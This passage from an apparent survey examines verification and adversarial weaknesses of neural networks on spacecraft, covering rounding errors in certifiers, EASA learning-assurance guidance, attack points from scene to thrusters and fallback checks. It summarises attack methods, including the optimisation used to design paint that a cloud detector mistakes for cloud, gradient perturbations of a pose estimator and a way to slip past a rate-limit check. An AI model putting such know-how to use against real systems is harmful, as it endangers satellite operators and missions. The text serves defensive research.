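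Rounding seems much less dangerous when nobody has tampered with the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that uses exact fractions and whose own code has a formal proof of correctness. It relies on a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, which limits how fast the winning class can lose its lead as the input changes. If the lead is $m$, the certifier accepts a picture when

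$$m > L\varepsilon.$$

A lead of 2 passes when $L = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, because the lead can shrink by at most $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual budgets found none for ordinary test images.

The result changed when Murray acted as an attacker who controls the parameters. He added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the network, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause small differences between scores to be lost to rounding. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 pictures. A search disproved 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in a similar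 way, it disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

Murray's repair makes the certifier subtract an allowance for rounding:

$$m > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $E$ is a proven limit on the effect of rounding for every input within the budget. The new certifier rejected all the certificates that the search had disproved. In 64-bit arithmetic the allowance cost nothing on the networks tested. In 32-bit arithmetic it lowered certified accuracy from 95.4% to 95.2% for the digit classifier and from 36.0% to 17.0% for the CIFAR-10 network. Measuring the CIFAR-10 network's rounding errors before deployment brought the second figure back up to 27.5%. The implementation handles only simple ReLU networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and the theory does not cover special hardware routines that combine several operations.

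Checking the network's actual program code would be more direct. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 examples of neural-network code in C, with known answers. The largest network had about 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the examples and wrong answers for 3%, and usually reached no conclusion. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. A 2026 version of ESBMC also gave no wrong answers, but only 114 correct ones.

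The competition has also tightened its rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke a property's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while the competition accepted another tool's counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if its input and the output a standard program computes from it meet the stated conditions exactly. This makes the results repeatable, but another computer could still round a borderline case differently.

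Szász and colleagues do not offer a sound verifier for deployed networks. They expect that one would need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of decimal or binary places, is another option because engineers can put a firm limit on its rounding errors.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Even a perfect verifier can prove only what someone has stated precisely. Manino and colleagues give the general form of a property as

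$$x \in D_{\text{in}} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in D_{\text{out}}.$$

For a rule about aircraft, $D_{\text{in}}$ is a range of distances, angles and speeds. To prove that a network recognises a spacecraft correctly, an engineer would need $D_{\text{in}}$ to contain every possible picture of that spacecraft and nothing else, with the correct pose for each. No formula describes that set, which is why engineers train a network for the task.

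As a substitute, engineers can define robustness around chosen pictures. This covers new photographs poorly, because moving the satellite sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by more than the budget. Even a proof of robustness around all 9,531 laboratory photographs of Tango might not cover the first picture taken in orbit. These proofs also do not address distribution shift, because they start from pictures that engineers already have.

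One way to state a broader property is to attach an image generator to the network. The competition included a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. In 2021 Sydney Katz and colleagues had joined this controller to a generator that produces an image from four numbers, which are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two values for other visual variation. The combined network takes these four numbers as input instead of every pixel, so a property can cover a range of positions. Several tools settled all 60 problems, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one. But the proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that a real camera's images are similar enough. The same difficulty would arise with a renderer for spacecraft.

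Controllers that receive a few measurements instead of images are better suited to verification. In one set of 80 problems, verification tools had to determine whether a small controller keeps a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, stable within a stated range of conditions. The network had 275 parameters and six inputs, and two tools solved every problem. Stability is a meaningful property to verify because engineers can define it mathematically. But the proof used a neural network as an approximate model of the drone's motion, and a real drone may behave differently.

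### What European guidance asks for

European aviation and space guidance therefore calls for several kinds of evidence rather than a single proof. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in March 2024. It applies to systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

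The paper asks developers to define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the model is meant to work. For a camera system, these might include ranges of distance, lighting and weather. Developers must then show that their training and test data represent those conditions, record how they trained the model, and test how well it performs on new data and under disturbances. They must also check the model again after converting it for its final hardware, where rounding can differ. The system should monitor whether it is still within its intended conditions, and developers must reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as a backup system.

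EASA calls this approach *learning assurance*, and formal proofs can contribute to it. In 2023 the agency and the company Collins Aerospace published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins also gave the verification competition problems based on networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Some of the properties to be checked require that small changes in the sensor readings change the estimate only slightly, and others that the estimate moves in the right direction as the readings change. Seven tools solved all 62 problems. These properties are useful because an engineer can explain why a sensible estimate should have them, but proving them does not show that the estimate is accurate.

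The *Machine Learning Handbook*, published by the European Cooperation for Space Standardization in November 2024, advises spacecraft developers on building reliable machine-learning functions and checking them throughout development. Its guidance is not binding, so mission teams still have to decide, through their own contracts and reviews, how much evidence is enough.

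## How these weaknesses apply to spacecraft and satellites

An attacker can interfere with a spacecraft's machine-learning model while engineers are training it on the ground, or during operation at several points from the scene the camera captures to the command sent to the thrusters. These attacks require very different levels of access. A landowner can change how a field looks from orbit, but changing the image inside the satellite's computer requires malware on board.

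### From the scene to the thrusters

A spacecraft may use a pose estimator to approach a satellite. A small processor in the camera turns light into pixel values and sends them to the flight computer, where programs exchange messages over a *software bus*. The pose estimator, a neural network, takes the picture from the bus and returns a pose. A navigation program combines the pose with other measurements, and a guidance program uses the result to decide when to fire the thrusters.

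The satellite's owner can change the scene by repainting the satellite or turning it to create glare. An outsider would have to fly another spacecraft close to the target, which few organisations can do. The Aerospace Corporation, in its catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, notes that proximity allows narrowly targeted interference and spoofing that are difficult from Earth.

The other points require access to equipment, data or accounts. A supplier could ship a camera that alters its own pictures, and someone with authority to send commands could replace the model. Many operators now rent ground stations through cloud services, and the UK government's *Cyber risks of cloud computing in the ground segment* (2025) describes this practice as expanding rapidly. Renting adds another company's systems to the path a new model takes to the satellite.

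| Point of attack | Weakness | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Physical adversarial examples, unfamiliar conditions | Control of the target's surface, movement or surroundings |
| Sensor | Altered inputs | A hostile supplier, or a signal or laser aimed at the sensor |
| Software bus | Digital adversarial examples | Malware on the flight computer |
| Stored model | Changed parameters, backdoors | Authority to send commands or files |
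| Training on the ground | Poisoning, backdoors | A role in supplying pictures, labels or a pretrained model |
| Upload | Replacement of the model | Control of a ground station or an operator's account |
| Language-model assistants for ground staff | Prompt injection | The ability to send text that the assistant will read |

### Paint that a network mistakes for cloud

Φsat-1, the predecessor of ESA's Φsat-2, carried a network called CloudScout that discarded cloudy pictures to save radio bandwidth. In *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021), Du, Law and colleagues rebuilt the network from its published design and searched for a painted pattern that would make it discard clear pictures too. Their copy had about 1.3 million parameters and classified 95.07% of test pictures correctly.

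Each picture records 13 bands of light, from deep blue to infrared, but the network uses only three: deep blue, ordinary blue and near infrared. A person looking at a colour picture sees red, green and blue. The two sets share only ordinary blue, so a paint can match its surroundings to a person and still look like cloud to the network.

The team measured how 80 exterior paints reflect light in every band. Each pixel $p$ of the pattern is a mixture of these paints,

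$$p = \sum_{q=1}^{80} m_q c_q, \qquad m_q \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{q=1}^{80} m_q = 1,$$

where $c_q$ lists the 13 measured values for paint $q$ and $m_q$ is its share of the mixture. The search adjusts the shares to minimise

$$-\sum_k \log f(D_k) + \alpha\,\Phi + \beta\,\Omega.$$

Here $f(D_k)$ is the network's confidence that clear scene $k$ is cloudy once the pattern is added. The term $\Phi$ measures how far the mixtures are from single paints on sale, and $\Omega$ measures how much the pattern's visible colours differ from those of the surrounding ground. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight these two terms. As in other physical attacks, the team varied the pattern's position, rotation and brightness during the search.

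In the team's example, the network labelled a clear scene containing the pattern as cloudy, with high confidence. The team assumed an attacker who knows the network's parameters, which is plausible because CloudScout's developers had published details of the model and its training data. But they added the pattern to images in software and did not photograph a painted one from orbit. Each pixel covers 20 by 20 metres of ground, so a pattern 50 pixels square would measure a kilometre on each side.

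A tarpaulin can hide a building for much less money, but the pattern makes the satellite discard the whole picture, which covers about 105 square kilometres.

Researchers have designed patches to fool models that find aircraft and cars in aerial pictures. According to Du and colleagues, only the study on cars included tests with real objects.

### An attack on a pose estimator and a detector for it

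Researchers at City, University of London (now City St George's) and the European Space Agency attacked a network that guides one spacecraft towards another. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023), Wang, Aouf and colleagues trained the network on rendered pictures of the satellite Jason-1. They simulated 13 approaches from 60 metres away to 10 metres, with 2,500 pictures in each. They then altered pictures with the fast gradient sign method. In one example, each pixel value changes by 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps.

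Their detector examines how the network arrives at a pose. It uses *Shapley values*, which divide an output among the features that produced it. Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two features present, 4 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 10 with both. The first feature raises the output by 4 if added before the second and by 8 if added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 6. The second feature's value, calculated the same way, is 4, and the two values add up to the full output of 10.

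An attack that changes the pose also tends to change these contributions. The team calculated approximate Shapley values near the end of the pose network and trained a second network, which keeps a memory of earlier pictures, to detect the change. It correctly classified 99.21% of rendered pictures as altered or unaltered. In a laboratory test with a scale model of Jason-1, its average accuracy was 96.29%.

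The results show that this attack leaves a recognisable trace, but the detector was trained and tested on the same single-step method. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for a change that alters the estimated pose while keeping the Shapley values close to normal. Attacks of this kind have defeated many earlier detectors. The attack in the study also requires the attacker to alter the image after the camera has taken it, and the team left physical attacks for later work.

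False alarms could be a problem even without an adaptive attacker. If the detector's error rate on unaltered pictures matches its overall error rate in the laboratory, it would raise about 93 false alarms during an approach of 2,500 pictures. Because real attacks would be rare, almost every alarm would be false. Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding would help if the errors were not clustered.

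An alarm also doesn't provide the correct pose. In an article for the university, Quadir quotes Wang as saying the primary objective is to reduce an attack's effect on guidance and control. The team was working on more robust pose networks to do this.

### Malware in simulated flight software

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran two attacks in a simulation built on NASA's core Flight System, open-source software that has flown on several missions. Using this software makes the setting more realistic than a test on a separate network, but both attacks rely on malware that can already change data or settings on the spacecraft.

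The first targeted a model that predicts changes in velocity, trained on sensor data from a flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. Training used gradient descent, which shifts each parameter by the gradient multiplied by a number called the *learning rate*. The malware raised this rate to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model:

| Learning rate | Malware active | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
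| 0.001 | No | about 0 |
| 0.05 | No | $3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 0.1 | No | $1.28 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 0.5 | No | $3.46 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 0.62 | Yes | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 0.9 | Yes | $8.8 \times 10^{25}$ |

The model was already useless at a rate of 0.05, without any attack. A simple case shows why. Let $e$ be the distance of one parameter from its best value, and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}ce^2$. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $e$ to

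$$(1 - \eta c)\,e.$$

With $c = 10$ and a rate of 0.001, the error shrinks by 1% per step. With a rate of 0.5, each step multiplies it by −4, and after 20 steps the squared error has grown by a factor of about $10^{24}$.

The malware changed a setting that would ruin anyone's training if chosen badly. Thummala and colleagues call this poisoning, although the malware did not corrupt any training examples. Only a spacecraft that retrains its model in flight would be vulnerable, and they acknowledge that such retraining has traditionally been rare. A simple check on the size of the output would detect errors this large.

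The second experiment used video from the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars and a network trained to find craters. The network stood in for the rover's real terrain navigation system, which compared camera images with a map made from orbit. The malware replaced each pixel value $x$ with a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $x$, which typically changes a value of 100 by about 10. Before the attack, the network identified unsafe landing sites with more than 50% confidence. Afterwards, it could not identify the craters.

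This noise is random, not chosen by using the gradient or searching for the network's weak points. The experiment shows that the crater network handled noisy pictures badly, but not how easily a small, deliberately chosen change would fool it. Malware in the same position could replace the pictures entirely, which would defeat a hand-written navigation program too.

The two experiments therefore mainly show the effects of a compromised computer. Thummala and colleagues expect that attackers who can send commands to a spacecraft would not bother with subtle attacks on its models. Their analysis of shared software is more relevant to adversarial fragility. Spacecraft were once mostly one-off designs, but common flight software and similar training data could let an attack developed for one mission work on another.

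### Risk scores without tests in orbit

In a February 2026 survey, Shigol and colleagues tried to compare the risks to different satellite systems by adapting FRAME, a general scoring method some of them had developed earlier. A language model guides the system's owner through a questionnaire, and FRAME combines the answers with expert judgement and success rates from published experiments. The team added weights for how easily an attacker could reach a model, ranging from 1.0 for users' equipment to 0.1 for the satellite's core systems, with ground systems at 0.7. They also weighted low orbits as more exposed than high ones, and private operators as more exposed than governments.

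They applied the method to five designs from published studies. These are the average scores for integrity attacks (wrong outputs):

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Aiming radio beams from a high orbit | 9.03 |
| Allocating beams and frequencies | 8.93 |
| Detecting unusual radio traffic | 8.34 |
| Detecting faults from telemetry | 7.23 |
| Avoiding jamming in a low orbit | 6.97 |

The paper's abstract calls anti-jamming and fault detection "especially vulnerable", yet these two systems have the lowest scores, and the paper does not explain the difference. There are other reasons to worry about them. A jammer can choose part of an anti-jamming model's input just by transmitting. If a fault detector misses a failing battery, the operator can lose the whole satellite. But another table in the paper rates adversarial examples as having little or no relevance to anti-jamming, while its scoring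 lists poisoning and evasion among the main threats to all five systems.

Shigol and colleagues chose the weights by judgement and then varied them. Integrity attacks such as poisoning stayed at the top each time, so the ranking of attack types doesn't depend on the exact weights. This doesn't show that success rates from experiments on the ground apply to satellites. The team did not attack any of the five systems, and they list tests on real hardware as future work. The scores are not probabilities, but they can help an operator decide what to examine first.

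### Why repair is harder in orbit

An operator who finds a weakness in a model on the ground can usually replace the model the same day. In *AI cybersecurity* (2025), Kaczmarek, who works for a space company, lists reasons this is harder in orbit: limited uplink capacity, little memory and processing power, the risk that an update fails, and missions that often last more than 15 years. A repair that requires different hardware is usually impossible.

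Larger models take longer to upload to a satellite. At 64 kilobits per second, a nine-minute pass, the length of InnoCube's test pass, could carry about 4.3 megabytes. The cloud detector that Du and colleagues rebuilt takes up 4.93 megabytes, so it would need two passes. At two bytes per parameter, Church and Nikolian's 840-million-parameter network would need about 390 passes, or more than three months at four passes a day. An operator could upload just the small set of parameters that Church and Nikolian added, but this would repair a weakness in the rest of the network only if the added parameters could compensate for it.

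Engineers make onboard models small for the same reasons. CloudScout had to fit in about 5 megabytes. Small models leave less room for defences, because a robust network can need many more parameters than one that is only accurate. Detectors also use power and computing time, and calculating exact Shapley values for a large network takes a lot of computation.

Radiation can cause errors even without an attacker. Computers commonly store a parameter as 32 bits, and a particle can flip one of them. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a parameter of 0.01 into about $3 \times 10^{36}$, whereas flipping the last bit changes it by less than one part in a million. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips, but those that remain can resemble an attack and, as Kaczmarek notes, make problems harder to diagnose.

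Engineers may also lack the data they need to investigate an error or test a fix. When a cloud filter wrongly discards a picture, it deletes the input they would need to examine. A pose estimator's operator may have few real pictures of the target with known poses, so a retrained network could pass every available test and still fail when the spacecraft reaches the target.

Attackers can also exploit updates. ESA designed Φsat-2 so that operators can install new applications in flight, which allows them to correct a bad model. An intruder with the right credentials could install a bad model the same way. Shigol and colleagues recommend authenticating the data used for retraining and keeping earlier versions of a model so that operators can reverse an update.

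### What attackers have done so far

Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations against the space sector in 2025. She searched hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other public sources. None of the operations reached a satellite in orbit, according to Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*. This means none of them reached a learned model on board a satellite.

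Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Swiss university where Poirier works, linked 124 operations to the war in Ukraine, according to Via Satellite's *Trawling Hacker Forums Uncovers Crucial Information on Space Cyber Attacks*, and 237 to the Israel-Hamas war, according to The Jerusalem Post. For the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) gives at least 25 between 28 February and 30 April, and calls this a likely undercount. These counts come from public sources, so they favour groups that advertise their attacks and may exaggerate their success, and they miss intruders who stay quiet.

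The best-known incidents involved ordinary computers. In 2022 an attack on the KA-SAT satellite network disrupted more than 40,000 terminals across Europe (World Economic Forum, 2025). The attackers broke into the network that managed customers' modems and used it to disable the modems. In March 2025 Poland's space agency disconnected itself from the internet to contain a breach (World Economic Forum, *Securing space tech*, 2025). In January 2026 researchers found stolen cloud credentials from dozens of aerospace and defence organisations, according to the company Kratos. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Just Spies and Saboteurs*, satellite operators describe such crime as a constant threat.

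None of these incidents involved an attempt to mislead a learned model. The evidence is less conclusive for models on the ground, because an intruder who copies a company's files may take a model or its training images without anyone noticing.

Attackers have good reasons to prefer simpler methods than adversarial examples. A stolen password may give them more control, and they can be sure it works. Satellite parts can also have simpler flaws. In November 2026, CYSAT, which runs conferences on space security, reported a flaw in a satellite radio that put 28 missions at risk. It also reported that one reaction wheel, a device that turns a satellite by spinning, did not use a digital signature to check its software. Attackers can also forge data on its way to the ground. Shigol and colleagues cite research on adding false fires to satellite observations by drowning out the real radio signal.

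This argument is weaker for attackers who control the scene but have no access to the spacecraft. A satellite owner who wants to confuse an approaching inspector may find it easier to repaint the satellite than to break into a foreign control centre. Better passwords and signed software would also make attacks through the scene more attractive by comparison. Past incidents provide little evidence about this, because few spacecraft have relied on learned models for important decisions, and a successful attack could look like an ordinary mistake.

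### Fallback modes and independent checks

Shigol and colleagues advise engineers to surround a learned model with conventional software that takes over when something looks wrong. As a backup for a cloud filter, the satellite could send a small preview of every picture it discards. Shrinking a picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 32 by 32 leaves only 1/256 as many pixels to send. A person could still see that most of the scene was clear, even if part of it contained a painted pattern.

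Backups for navigation and attitude control are harder to design. The guardrail programs on the US Air Force Research Laboratory's 2026 flight ran only in shadow mode, so the flight did not test whether they could take over safely. A deliberate attack can also make the conventional part of a spacecraft fail.

*The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma* (McAmis, Willison and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation that contained no learned model. The simulated satellite used NASA's core Flight System and had three star trackers, which are cameras that work out its orientation from the stars. One tracker came from a hostile supplier. A program called a limit checker could switch off any tracker whose readings changed too much or too little from one second to the next. The hostile tracker changed its readings by an amount halfway between these limits.

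The satellite did not reach its target orientation in any test with false data. With one star tracker and no attack, its total pointing error over the manoeuvre was about 5.1. When that tracker was hostile, the total rose to between 161 and 230, depending on the limits. Adding two healthy trackers reduced it only to between 74 and 157. Stricter limits did not solve the problem, because some switched off healthy trackers and caused the manoeuvre to fail even without an attack. Redundancy worked much better when the hostile tracker sent correct readings at the wrong times, and the manoeuvre took only about 3.4% longer.

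The harm from a false reading depends largely on how a system combines its sensors. Suppose three sensors report angles of 10.0°, 10.1° and 40°. Averaging them gives 20.0°, which is badly wrong, but taking the middle value gives 10.1°. McAmis and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the trackers with each other would expose this attack if only one of them was hostile. The comparison might not help if all three came from the same supplier. The researchers also warn that a satellite's safe mode, the simple state it enters after a fault, may rely on the same star tracker.

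In April 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft ran into the satellite it was supposed to approach. NASA's investigators found that its collision-avoidance system had relied on the same inaccurate navigation data as the rest of its guidance. The failure involved no attacker or neural network, but a backup system would have the same flaw if it relied on the same pose estimator as the main guidance system.

The laws of motion provide one check that an attacker can't change. If a spacecraft is approaching an object at 10 centimetres per second, the distance between them should shrink by 10 centimetres each second. A program that allows an error of 5 centimetres per reading would reject a sudden jump of several metres. But if the program treats each accepted reading as its new starting point, an attacker who adds 4 centimetres every second could build up an error of 2.4 metres in a minute.

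A laser rangefinder accurate to 10 centimetres would expose that error within a few seconds, because it measures distance without using the camera or the network. It would not detect a wrong orientation, and it would add weight and use power.

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong, but the spacecraft can retreat without resolving it. Engineers can plan an approach so that the spacecraft drifts clear of the target if its thrusters stop firing, and set a distance at which it abandons the approach if the sensors still disagree. An attacker could still use this rule to keep an inspection spacecraft away by making its sensors disagree.
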